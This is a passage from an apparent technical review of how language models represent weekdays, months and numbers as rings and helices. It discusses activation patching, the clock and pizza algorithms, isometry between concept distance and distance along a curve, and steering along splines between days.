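The effect faded in later layers. Other patches showed that attention copies the starting day to the last token of the prompt around layers 15 to 17, after which changing the original token has little effect. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, found similar timing with the same month prompts in newer versions of Llama and Mistral and in Qwen 2.5. Adding the difference between two months' centroids to the starting month's activation changed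 the models' preferences mainly in the first two thirds of the layers. Because this moved the whole activation from one centroid towards another, the result supports the timing but does not show that the ring in particular caused the change.

### Is it the same ring?

The probe in this experiment was fitted to calendar prompts, so its plane might have had little to do with the ring from the SAE. Engels and colleagues therefore repeated the weekday experiment in Mistral with the layer 8 plane from their search, which used an SAE trained on a large collection of general text. They projected the calendar activations onto this plane, where the activations also formed a ring, and fitted a circular probe within it.

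At layer 8, the average score difference was −2.01 with the SAE plane and −2.58 with the plane from the calendar prompts. These differences are log-odds, so they correspond to typical odds of about 7 to 1 and 13 to 1 in favour of the new answer. But the SAE plane worked better across layers. When the researchers used both layer-8 probes at layer 6, the SAE probe still reached −2.32, while the calendar-prompt probe had almost no effect (0.029). This links the ring in ordinary text to the one that affects the answers, and suggests that the calendar-prompt probe had partly fitted details of a single layer.

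*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows that a patch can also mislead by changing the output through a route the model does not normally use. Suppose one direction in an activation varies with the day but has no effect on later layers, while a second direction affects the answer but normally hardly varies. A patch along the diagonal between them picks up the difference in days from the first direction, but also moves the activation along the second. This changes the answer, even though the model does not normally use either direction to get from the day to the answer.

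The same can happen with larger subspaces, so it could affect the circular patch too. But Engels and colleagues looked for their plane among the five components along which the activations vary most, and a direction that hardly varies should contribute little to those. The SAE plane also worked, which makes an accident even less likely. The averaging may be a bigger problem, because a normal prompt would not produce an average activation with one day added to it.

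### From the starting day to the answer

The patches show that, in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, a plane at the starting token encodes a day or month that the model uses to produce its answer. They provide less evidence about how the model uses the ring's circular order.

Engels and colleagues placed Mistral's activation at points all over the plane, from the centre out to twice the ring's radius, and recorded which day scored highest. They conclude that the angle encodes the day, but the highest-scoring day would also depend mainly on the angle if the model treated the seven positions as separate labels. The researchers also tested phrases such as "very early on Monday" to see whether positions between the days have a meaning. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) have since reopened that question in *Spokes, not a Ring*.

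The patches also don't show which algorithm the model uses. To add two days to Thursday, a model could move two sevenths of the way around the ring, look up the answer in a memorised table of 49 cases, or convert Thursday to a number and do ordinary addition. All three methods need the starting day, so replacing Monday with Thursday would change the answer from Wednesday to Saturday whichever one the model used.

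Engels and colleagues suspected that the model used a method based on rotation, partly because they found a second ring for the answer at the last token in later layers. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, repeated the search for rings in Llama 3.1 8B and also found one at the starting day. But they found no reliable ring for the answer at the last token until layers 22 to 25, although the model had already combined the day and the duration at layer 18.

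## Do models calculate by turning around a loop?

The idea that a model might add days by rotation comes from small networks trained only on modular addition. Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, trained a small transformer to add numbers modulo 53. It soon memorised its training examples but failed on new ones, and the first two principal components of its number vectors showed no pattern. Much later it began to get new sums right, a delayed success that researchers call grokking. By the time it got them all right, the numbers lay on a circle.

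### Adding angles

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) works out how such a network uses its circle. Its main example is a one-layer transformer trained on 30 percent of all sums modulo 113. The network's method is now called the clock algorithm. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) explains the name with a meeting that starts at 10, lasts three hours and ends at 1.

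Turning around a circle can show which day comes five days after Friday. If the seven days are evenly spaced around the circle, each step is 360/7, or about 51.4 degrees. With Monday at 0 degrees, Friday is four steps along, at 205.7 degrees. Adding five days turns it another 257.1 degrees, to 462.9 degrees. That is one full turn plus 102.9 degrees, or two steps past Monday, so the answer is Wednesday.

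A network has to do this with coordinates. Adding two vectors does not add their angles, but multiplying their coordinates in the right combinations does. With $A$ for Friday's angle and $B$ for the five-day turn,

$$\cos(A+B)=\cos A\cos B-\sin A\sin B\approx(-0.90)(-0.22)-(-0.43)(-0.97)\approx-0.22,$$

$$\sin(A+B)=\sin A\cos B+\cos A\sin B\approx(-0.43)(-0.22)+(-0.90)(-0.97)\approx0.97.$$

The point $(-0.22,\,0.97)$ is Wednesday's place on the circle. The network then scores each day by the inner product of that day's point with this one. Wednesday scores 1, Tuesday and Thursday score 0.62, and the other days score less.

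If the 113 numbers were on a single circle, the right answer would score less than 0.2 percent higher than its neighbours. Nanda and colleagues' network instead adds up the scores from five circles, each with the numbers in a different order. On one of them, consecutive numbers are 14 places apart. All five scores are high only at the right answer. A formula built from the five circles' frequencies accounted for 95 percent of the variance in the network's scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the predictions much worse, while removing everything else made them better.

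### The same circle with another algorithm

A circle doesn't prove that a network uses the clock algorithm. Zhong and colleagues trained a transformer with constant attention, which cannot do the multiplication in the same way. Its numbers still formed circles, but it used a different method, which they call the pizza algorithm. It takes the midpoint between the two numbers' points. If $a$ and $b$ now stand for the two angles, the midpoint is

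$$\cos\!\left(\tfrac{a-b}{2}\right)\left(\cos\tfrac{a+b}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{a+b}{2}\right).$$

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network can compute the answer from the line. This fails when the two points are opposite each other, because their midpoint is the centre whatever the sum. Using several circles makes up for these failures. The network got 32.8 percent of sums right with one circle and 91.4 percent with three. When Zhong and colleagues isolated a single circle, the pizza formula explained 99 percent of the variance in the scores, and the clock formula explained 75 percent.

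Other networks in the study solved the task without a circle. The number of circles also varies. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that Nanda and colleagues' transformers used three to eight frequencies, while in one-layer networks without attention the number of frequencies was about half the modulus.

### Numbers on a helix

All these networks learned only modular addition. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) looked for the clock algorithm in three general language models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used the 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99, and the models got between 77 and 98 percent of them right.

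They modelled the activation for a number $a$ as a linear function of nine quantities: $a$ itself, and

$$\cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\qquad\text{for } T=2,\,5,\,10,\,100.$$

The first quantity places the numbers along a line. The ring with period 10 gives the last digit, and the one with period 2 separates odd from even. A line combined with one ring is an ordinary helix, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call this shape a generalised helix.

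To test it, they replaced the activation at the first number with the activation the helix predicts for a different number, and measured how much this raised the score of the answer for the new number. For comparison, they did the same with the whole activation, with the same number of principal components, and with a polynomial in $a$. The table gives the largest effect of each method across layers.

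| Task | Whole activation | Helix | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a+b$ | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| $a-23$ | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| $a\times1.5$ | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| $a\div5$, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| Solve $x-a=0$ | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

The helix does well on addition and subtraction. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the original helix's success doesn't come merely from having nine quantities to fit. On the last three tasks, the helix does worse than the principal components, which suggests that the activations contain information about numbers that the helix doesn't capture. The line contributes little to addition, where the rings alone scored 6.83.

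In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark traced the calculation in more detail. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for $a$ and $b$ to the last token. The feed-forward parts of layers 14 to 18 build the helix for $a+b$, and those of layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. Twenty of the 448 attention heads reproduced 84 percent of the effect of all 448. Eleven of these carried $a$ and $b$, five passed the sum to the output, and four did some of both.

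Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models use the clock algorithm, but this is the least secure part of the account. They show a helix for each input number and another for the sum, but they could not isolate the multiplications in between. The pizza algorithm also starts with rings for the inputs and ends with a ring for the sum, so the helices alone don't rule it out. They also found that the sum's helix had less effect in Llama than in the other two models. They suspect this is because Llama's feed-forward layers are gated, meaning each neuron multiplies two separate readings of the activation.

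### Friday plus five as ordinary addition

A model that adds numbers this way could use the same mechanism to calculate with days of the week. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht and colleagues tested whether Llama 3.1 8B does this. For example, to find the day five days after Friday, the model could count Monday as day 1 and Friday as day 5, add $5+5=10$, and then subtract 7 to get day 3, Wednesday. Turning around a ring of weekdays also gives Wednesday, but without 10 as an intermediate result, because 3 and 10 are the same point on a ring of seven.

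They first looked for where the calculation happens by finding small subspaces that each hold one part of the question, such as the starting month. Copying the starting-month subspace from "six months after October" into "two months after April", for example, should replace April with October and make the answer December. For weekdays, they could swap the starting day or the duration at the last token just before the feed-forward part of layer 18, and they got the expected result over 98 percent of the time. Just after the feed-forward part, they could no longer swap either cleanly, but they could swap the answer. Months, hours and plain addition followed much the same pattern, which suggested that all four tasks use one mechanism.

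The search chooses subspaces because patching them works, so it could find a mechanism that the model does not normally use. Patching between different tasks is a harder test. When Feucht and colleagues patched from "six months after August" into plain addition prompts, Llama tended to answer 14, the sum of 6 and 8. Across the month questions, it gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, over 60 percent of the time, and it never answered with a month. Patching from $6+8$ into month questions made it answer "February".

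The most telling result is that patching from questions with the same answer but different sums produced different numbers. March, for example, is the answer whether the sum is 3 or 15. Those two sums share one position on a ring of twelve months, so that position alone could not explain the difference.

Llama's mistakes also fit ordinary addition. If it rotated around a loop, the step from December to January would be like any other. But Llama answered every month question correctly when the sum was 12 or less, and only 55 percent when the sum was over 12, which takes the count past December. Part of that drop could come from long durations, since the questions went up to 24 months. But the published scores imply that even with durations of a year or less, Llama answered only about two thirds of the questions that went past December correctly.

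### Rings inside the addition

Llama's addition still involves rings. Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on plain sums and found rings with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. They used the same probes to find rings in the calendar questions, with periods that suit decimal numbers rather than weeks or years.

They then identified 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2 percent of the layer's neurons, whose output went largely into the subspace for the sum. The table shows Llama's accuracy when they set these neurons to zero, and when they instead set all the layer's other neurons to zero. The calendar task results cover durations of up to one full cycle.

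| Task | Normal | Without the 28 neurons | With only the 28 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% |
| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% |
| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% |
| Addition | 95% | 24% | 86% |

The neurons divide into groups by period, and each group writes to the ring with the same period. Together, a group's neurons produce a vector whose angle matches the sum on that ring. For calendar questions, about 17 of the 28 neurons use one of their two readings for the starting point and the other for the duration. In the hours task, one reading of a period-5 neuron responds to starting hours that are multiples of five, and the other responds to durations one more than a multiple of five. The neuron multiplies the two readings, which is the kind of operation the clock algorithm needs, although a neuron this selective also resembles an entry in a small lookup table.

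The short periods help separate neighbouring answers. On the ring with period 100, 14 and 15 are only 3.6 degrees apart, but on the ring with period 2 they are opposite each other. When Feucht and colleagues set just the two odd-even neurons to zero, probability moved from the correct month to the months next to it.

The evidence from steering the rings was less convincing. For "four months after March", turning them from 7 to 6 should change the answer from July to June. Such changes worked on average, but only after Feucht and colleagues enlarged the rings to ten times their normal size, and they largely failed for some questions, such as "three months after January". Later layers probably also use information outside these rings.

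The numbering of weekdays is also less simple than the Friday example suggests. Patching from weekday questions into addition gave numbers four higher than expected, as if Monday were 5 and Friday 9, so Friday plus five would come out as 14. Yet steering worked best with Saturday as 0. The two numberings may be the same. If Monday is 5, Saturday is 10, and the weekday task mainly uses periods of 2, 5 and 10, on which 10 and 0 coincide. Feucht and colleagues do not claim to understand how Llama numbers the days.

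### What the weekday ring is for

Engels and colleagues showed that moving an activation around the weekday ring still changes the answer. The two findings are compatible because moving the activation changes the starting day at that day's token, and the model does the addition later, at the last token.

The ring can therefore carry the input while the model does the sum elsewhere. Engels and colleagues had called such rings "the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks", but Feucht and colleagues' results support a narrower role, at least in Llama 3.1 8B.

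In between, the model has to convert a position on the ring into a number. A linear map cannot do this alone, because it can stretch or flatten a ring of seven evenly spaced points but cannot move them to their numbers' positions on a ring of ten. Some non-linear step must do the conversion, perhaps in the feed-forward layers at the day's token. Feucht and colleagues also do not establish how Llama gets from 14 back to February after the addition.

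Their results cover only one model and only questions that count forwards. A model might handle "four months before July", or the number of months from July to September, differently. Attention heads rotate curves when a model counts characters, so a model can calculate with such a shape. But finding a ring of months in a model doesn't show that the model calculates with it, since Karkada and colleagues found similar rings in simple word vectors, which do no calendar arithmetic.

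## What does distance along a curve represent?

Suppose the twelve months lie evenly around a ring. January is six times as far from July as from February along the ring, just as it is on the calendar, but less than four times as far in a straight line. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) argue that distance along the curve, rather than straight-line distance, reflects meaning. They prove that, under two assumptions, it matches the distances between a variable's values, however the curve bends.

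### Values with distances between them

Modell and colleagues rewrite Engels and colleagues' sum of multi-dimensional features as

$$h=\sum_f \rho_f\,v_f,\qquad |v_f|=1 .$$

For each feature $f$ in the text, the number $\rho_f$ gives its strength and the direction $v_f$ gives its value. In Olah's picture of the weekdays, $v_f$ specifies a day's ray and $\rho_f$ is the distance along it. If a feature is one-dimensional, $v_f$ never changes.

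They then define a feature as a metric space, which is a set $Z$ of possible values with a distance $d(z,z')$ between any two of them. For dates, $Z$ is a circle 365 days long and $d$ is the number of days between two dates by the shorter way round, so 31 December is one day from 1 January. For nested categories, $d$ can be a distance through the tree of categories. For a feature that is either present or absent, $Z$ has a single value.

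The first assumption links values to vectors. It requires a map $\phi$ that gives each value $z$ its own unit vector $\phi(z)$ and is continuous, so that a small change in the value moves the vector only slightly. The representation manifold is the set of all these vectors:

$$M=\{\phi(z): z\in Z\}.$$

If $Z$ is closed and bounded, the map from $M$ back to $Z$ is continuous too, and the two have the same topology. An interval becomes a curve with two ends and a circle becomes a closed loop. The map can bend and stretch $Z$ but cannot tear it or glue parts of it together. (Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, keeps the continuous map but attaches no distance to the concept.)

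A line is enough to represent a single number $z$, but Modell and colleagues offer the working hypothesis that a curve bending through several dimensions lets a linear function of the activation compute more about $z$. If $z$ has its own direction and $z^2$ has another, a weighted sum of coordinates can compute any quadratic in $z$, such as one that peaks in the middle of the range. In their construction, polynomials up to order $p$ take $p+2$ dimensions, one of which keeps every vector at length 1. The rippled curves for character counts are a more elaborate case of the same kind.

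### From cosine similarity to distance

The first assumption does not restrict how much the map stretches $Z$, so half the curve could belong to a single decade. The second assumption does. It holds that, for values close enough together, cosine similarity depends only on the distance between them:

$$\cos\big(\phi(z),\phi(z')\big)=g\big(d(z,z')^2\big)\qquad\text{whenever } d(z,z')\le\varepsilon .$$

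The function $g$ can be unknown, but it must have a continuous second derivative and satisfy $g'(0)<0$, so that it falls as the distance grows from zero. The assumption doesn't constrain values further apart than $\varepsilon$.

The squared straight-line distance between two unit vectors is 2 minus twice their cosine. Since $g(0)=1$, two nearby values satisfy

$$|\phi(z)-\phi(z')|^2=2-2g(d^2)\approx-2g'(0)\,d^2 .$$

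A short step of length $d$ in the concept space therefore becomes a step of length about $\sqrt{-2g'(0)}\,d$ in the activation space. To measure a longer path, cut it into $n$ equal steps and add up their lengths. The error in each step shrinks at least as fast as $1/n^2$, so the total error shrinks at least as fast as $1/n$ and vanishes in the limit. If $\eta$ is a path through the concept space and $\gamma$ is the matching path along the manifold, their lengths are related by

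$$L(\gamma)=\sqrt{-2g'(0)}\;L(\eta).$$

The factor is the same for every path, so the shortest route between two values in the concept space corresponds to the shortest route along the manifold. When $d$ is the length of the shortest route in the concept space, as with dates around a calendar, distances along the manifold equal concept distances up to a choice of unit. Mathematicians call this an isometry.

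The second assumption already contains most of the conclusion. Because $g$ is the same everywhere, a day in March is as long on the curve as a day in October, and the theorem follows from adding up these equal steps. The main question is therefore whether models space values this evenly.

### A round loop and a bent one

Let $t$ be a month's angle around the year, with 30 degrees per month. On the circle $(\cos t,\sin t)$, the cosine similarity between two months is the cosine of the angle between them. Now bend the loop into four dimensions:

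$$\phi(t)=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\,(\cos t,\ \sin t,\ \cos 2t,\ \sin 2t).$$

Every point still has length 1, and two months separated by an angle $t$ have a cosine similarity of $(\cos t+\cos 2t)/2$. The theorem's formula gives a length of 0.52 per month along the circle and 0.83 along the bent loop.

| Months apart | Circle, straight line | Circle, along the curve | Bent loop, straight line | Bent loop, along the curve |
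|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.41 | 1.66 |
| 3 | 1.41 | 1.57 | 1.73 | 2.48 |
| 6 | 2.00 | 3.14 | 1.41 | 4.97 |

Straight-line distance understates how far apart distant months are on the circle. It still ranks them correctly there, but not on the bent loop, where January is as close to July as to March, and closer to July than to April. Ranking months by cosine similarity would give the wrong order on the bent loop, even though distance along the curve is still proportional to the number of months between them.

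### Colours, dates and years

Modell and colleagues tested the theory on three variables. For colours and dates they used OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, a model that turns a whole text into one vector of 3,072 numbers. The colour names came from an online survey, with the palest colours and most of those named after fruits or gemstones removed, and the dates were short texts such as "1st January". Only the test on years used activations from inside a model that predicts text. These were the 20th-century activations from layer 7 of GPT-2 small, which Engels and colleagues had isolated with an SAE.

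They first proposed a concept distance for each variable. Then they checked the second assumption by plotting cosine similarity against squared concept distance, and checked the theorem's prediction that distance along the curve is proportional to concept distance. To estimate distance along the curve, they linked each point to its nearest neighbours and found the shortest route through the links.

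| Variable | Proposed distance | Does distance along the curve match it? |
|---|---|---|
| Colours | Angle between hues on the colour wheel | Weakly |
| Dates | Days, by the shorter way round the year | Yes, correlation 0.97 |
| Years | Number of years | No |
| Years | Difference in log(2019 − year) | Yes, correlation 0.99 |

The years lie along the curve in almost perfect order, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but recent years are further apart. Modell and colleagues therefore tried a logarithmic scale that counts back from 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is nearly six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901, and the curve's halfway point is at about 1970.

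For dates, cosine similarity matched distance in the calendar only when the dates were close together, but distance along the curve matched it over the whole year, as the theory predicts for a loop that bends. The weekday and month rings in Mistral 7B also bend. When Modell and colleagues scaled those activations to length 1 and plotted three components, the points rose and fell along the third, which the original two-dimensional plots couldn't show.

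The high correlations are only limited evidence that the years are evenly spaced along the curve. If the years followed the logarithmic scale exactly, distances along the curve would still have a correlation of about 0.93 with the number of years between dates, because years far apart on one scale are usually far apart on the other. Some stretches could therefore be uneven even with the correlation of 0.97 for dates. The plots are better evidence, since uneven spacing makes the points fan out around the line.

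The embeddings also matched a simple distance only after Modell and colleagues reduced them to their first few principal components. They report that the other components often have clear structure too, although these are usually dismissed as noise. They think similarity in meaning involves much more than position on a calendar or a colour wheel. If so, the match holds only for a selected part of the embedding, and distance in the whole embedding also reflects other properties.

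### Who chooses the distance?

Modell and colleagues adopted the logarithmic scale after the even scale failed, and tested it on the same hundred years. There is a reason for choosing 2019, but a scale chosen after another failed on the same data is more likely to fit than one fixed in advance.

For a one-dimensional variable, there is always some scale on which the distance between two values equals the distance along the curve. If you define the distance between 1900 and 1950 as the length of the curve between them, and do the same for every other pair of years, the match is perfect. *Matrix factorisation and the interpretation of geodesic distance* (Whiteley, Gray and Rubin-Delanchy, 2021), an earlier work behind the theory, derives a general version of this for a table of similarities that depends on hidden positions in a smooth, well-behaved way. In one dimension, distance along the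 resulting curve always equals the distance between hidden positions once they are relabelled in a way that keeps their order. In the paper's example, a curve built from daily temperature records for 2,211 cities, the order of the cities along the curve followed their latitude. The paper uses order as its check because the theory does not fix the spacing.

The claim that the years are isometric to *some* time line therefore has almost no content. The experiment found that the years are in order and that a simple formula describes their spacing. Two dimensions allow less freedom, because no relabelling of latitude and longitude can turn distances on a sphere into distances on a flat chart.

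One remedy is to test the same scale on other data. In *The Other Mind*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) asked twelve models to rate the similarity of pairs of years between 1525 and 2524. For six of them, including GPT-4o, a logarithmic distance measured from 2025 predicted the ratings best. The same distance explained 57 percent of the variance in cosine similarity between the years' vectors in text-embedding-3-large, but the number of edits needed to turn one year's digits into the other's explained nearly as much, 54 percent. This gives the logarithmic scale some support, but the test is indirect because the theory links cosine similarity to distance only for nearby values, and Li and colleagues measured it over centuries.

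Another remedy is to compare several candidate distances. In *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025) tested seven candidates, including a line, a circle, a logarithmic line and a set of equally separated clusters. For each one, they fitted a linear projection of the activations into three dimensions so that straight-line distances matched the candidate's, then scored it on held-out examples. A circle fitted dates best, and shuffled labels fitted badly. But the scores of different shapes were often so close that the team needed 500 rounds of resampling to choose between them. A logarithmic line fitted durations best, which may only reflect the roughly logarithmic spacing of the durations in the prompts.

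The best distance also depended on the question. Given sentences about dates, Llama 3.2 3B arranged the dates in a circle at the last token when the prompt asked who came first, but in separate clusters when it asked who was born in spring. Calendar distance cannot describe both arrangements, so the distance between concepts may be defined only for a given task and place in the network.

A distance measured outside the model is harder to adjust. Goodfire's *Finding the Tree of Life in Evo 2* (2025) reports that, in a model trained on DNA, distance along a curved manifold reflects how closely species are related. In *How high is 'high'?*, Sansford, Whiteley and Rubin-Delanchy (2025) found evidence that the activity of grid cells, brain cells involved in navigation, is isometric to physical space. Most variables of meaning, including tense and colour, have no such external measure of distance.

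Lengths along a curve in activation space, like angles, depend on which inner product is chosen. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) cites a proposal to base distance on how much the model's output probabilities differ. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports that, for weekdays and months in Llama 3.1 8B, distances along a curve through the activations roughly matched distances along a curve through the model's output probabilities. This comparison doesn't assume calendar distances, but some agreement is likely because the model computes its outputs from its activations.

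### Seven points and a curve

The theorem is about continuous paths, so it does not apply to a variable with only seven possible values, whose representation manifold is seven separate points. To use the theorem for weekdays, one has to assume that a continuous variable, such as time through the week, underlies the names.

Even then, the weekday names do not determine the shape of the curve between them. Seven evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1 are 0.87 apart in a straight line and 0.90 apart along the circle. A curve that bends outwards between the points could have any greater length and still pass through all seven. The estimate from nearest neighbours uses the straight-line 0.87 for each step, so it gives the spacing of the points without measuring the curve between them. The second assumption also cannot be tested if it holds only for distances shorter than a day, because no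 two weekdays are that close.

The estimate improves with more points, because the gaps between neighbours are much smaller with a hundred years or 365 dates. Whiteley and colleagues warn that their method, which uses a similar estimate, is likely to perform poorly with few points. Noise causes a different error when it falsely links two parts of the curve that are far apart along it but close together in space. A single false link creates a shortcut that makes many of the estimated distances far too short. Modell and colleagues say that researchers often have to remove such links by hand, which requires a view about where the curve should go.

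## Do the points between Monday and Tuesday mean anything?

A cubic spline is the usual way to fit a smooth closed curve through the seven weekday centroids. It joins pieces of cubic polynomial so that the curve has no corners. A spline would also pass through seven random points, so the fit is no evidence that the points on the curve between Monday and Tuesday represent anything in the model.

Gupta and colleagues use the term "continuous manifold assumption" for the belief that every point on such a curve has a meaning. They argue that to support it, researchers have to show that ordinary inputs produce activations in the gaps, and that those activations affect the model's behaviour as an in-between value should. For weekdays, the two candidate meanings for an in-between point are the time of day and uncertainty between two days.

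### Very early on Monday

Engels and colleagues noted that the days in their plots sat at the corners of a heptagon, with nothing between them. To look for points in between, they ran Mistral 7B on phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". They projected the layer 30 activations onto the two leading principal components of the weekday activations. The "very early" version of each day lay towards the previous day, and the "very late" version towards the next. "Morning" and "evening" had a similar effect.

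The shifts go in the right direction, which suggests that the ring has something to do with time. But the experiment only plots the points. It doesn't compare "very early" with phrases unrelated to time, or test whether the shift changes what the model writes.

### Steering along a spline

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* provides stronger evidence for continuity. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" and recorded the activation at the last token before the answer, in layer 28 of 32. The Wednesday centroid is the average activation over every question whose answer is Wednesday. They reduced the activations to 64 principal components and fitted a closed spline through the seven days' centroids.

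They fitted a second spline to the model's outputs. Each output is a list of eight probabilities, one for each day and one for all other tokens combined. The average outputs for the seven days also form a ring. Goodfire's *manifold steering*, a plain-language account of the work, explains that when the model answers Monday, it gives Sunday and Tuesday more probability than Thursday.

The next experiment steered the model by moving the activation from one centroid to the other, for each pair of days, in 50 steps along either the spline or a straight line. Along the spline from Monday to Thursday, the probability shifted to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Along a straight line, it jumped between days that are not neighbours, which the paper calls teleportation.

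To measure how natural the outputs were, they added up the distances from each output $p$ to the nearest point $q$ on the output spline, using

$$d(p,q)=-\log\sum_i\sqrt{p_i\,q_i},$$

which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. They also worked backwards. They chose a path along the output spline, searched for activations that would produce it, and measured how closely those activations followed the activation spline, with 1 as a perfect match. They ran the same tests on months, letters ("two letters after M") and ages.

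| Task | Distance from natural outputs: spline | Distance from natural outputs: straight line | Match to spline: activations found backwards | Match to spline: straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The spline does better in every row, although the steering comparison is not quite even. Straight-line steering replaced the whole activation, while spline steering replaced only its 64 leading components.

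These results show that going from Monday to Thursday works better by way of Tuesday and Wednesday, but they show much less about the points between neighbouring days. A spline through a ring of seven points is almost straight between neighbours, so a path of straight lines from each day to the next would probably do nearly as well. The output spline, which sets the standard of naturalness, is also interpolated between the seven average outputs it passes through.

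The clearest reason for doubt is that steering from the letter C to Q also gave a smooth, ordered transition, even though there is no letter between C and D. So a smooth change in the output can't show that the points along the way mean anything.

A calculation shows why the change might be smooth anyway. Suppose Monday's score is 4 higher than Tuesday's at Monday's centroid and 4 lower at Tuesday's centroid, and that the difference changes evenly in between. Monday's share of the two days' combined probability is then 98 percent at the start, 88 percent a quarter of the way along, 50 percent at the midpoint and 2 percent at the end. This would happen even if no text ever produced an activation at the midpoint. Close to the output, where few layers remain to process the activation, the scores may well change in roughly this way.

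### Seven steps around the ring

Gupta and colleagues therefore steered much earlier. They fitted the same kind of spline in Llama 3.1 8B but used everyday sentences, such as "On Monday, she missed her train." For a sentence about day $s$, they replaced the activation $a$ at the day's token with

$$x=a+\sigma(u)-c_s ,$$

where $c_s$ is the centroid for that day and $\sigma(u)$ is the point at position $u$ on the spline. As $u$ increases, the activation moves around the ring and everything else about the sentence stays as it was.

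When they did this at layer 2, the model's output hardly changed while the activation was near a weekday's centroid, then changed quickly as the activation crossed the gap to the next one. At layer 28 the output changed much more smoothly, as Wurgaft and colleagues had found.

Steering at layer 2 also gave steps on Wurgaft and colleagues' own questions. But this experiment differs from the layer 28 one in token as well as layer. At layer 2 it moves the day in the question, while the layer 28 experiment moves the answer, which is not yet present at the last token in layer 2. The steps are therefore compatible with the smooth steering of the answer, but they show that we can't infer from smooth steering near the output how the model treats the day it has read.

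Steps of this kind are common in language models. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took pairs of prompts that differ only in the last word, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence ending in "in". They replaced the last token's activation after the first layer with a series of mixtures of the two prompts' activations. For dissimilar pairs, the output barely changed at first, jumped near the middle and then barely changed again. The jumps were absent in untrained models and grew sharper with training and model size.

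Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus: Where and how they emerge*, traced the flat stretches in GPT-2 Large to the feed-forward parts of the layers. Holding the output of those parts fixed removed the plateaus, while holding attention's output fixed made little difference. Each layer flattened them a bit more, so they were sharpest when many layers lay between the intervention and the measurement. This helps explain the difference between layer 2 and layer 28.

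If the activations a model normally produces lie on plateaus, low sensitivity to small changes at a point could be a sign that the model normally produces that activation. Gupta and colleagues tested this around the ring. At each combination of 56 angles and 17 distances from the centre, they calculated how strongly each number in the layer 28 activation responds to a tiny change in each number at layer 2, and combined these responses into one measure of sensitivity. The map of this measure had seven minima, one at each day of the week. The low-sensitivity regions also extended inwards and outwards from the ring like the spokes of a wheel, which gave the paper its title.

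The table shows how many times more sensitive each model was between the days than at them.

| Direction of the tiny change | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| A random direction outside the ring's subspace | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions combined | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

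The pattern is strong only for movement along the ring. When all directions are combined, the difference is 12 percent in Llama and almost zero in GPT-2 XL. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) also notes that models are more sensitive to changes in some directions than in others.

The seven weekday words in the vocabulary amplify the pattern but don't fully explain it. Their scores change a lot as the activation moves around the ring, so they could have produced the pattern on their own. When Gupta and colleagues removed them from the output, the overall effect became much smaller, but the seven peaks remained. Random sets of other words showed the same pattern, and the words that followed it most closely had unembeddings no more similar to the weekdays' than average.

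Gupta and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody yet knows what causes plateaus, or whether low sensitivity reliably identifies activations that a model normally produces. A model's output could also change in steps if it stored the exact time on the ring but later layers mostly used just the day. Uneven sensitivity is therefore compatible with a continuous variable, so the answer also depends on what lies between the days on the ring.

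### Is there a clock on the ring?

If the ring were a clock for the whole week, each day would span about 51 degrees. With noon at the day's centroid, the hours closest to midnight would lie nearly 26 degrees from it on either side.

Gupta and colleagues ran Llama on sentences of the form "It was [time] on [day]", with 22 different hours and all seven days, and recorded the activation at the day's token. Earlier hours shifted the activation towards the previous day and later hours towards the next, as Engels and colleagues had found. But the largest shift was 6.3 degrees, while the centroids of neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy" and "notably dusty", shifted the activation by about as much.

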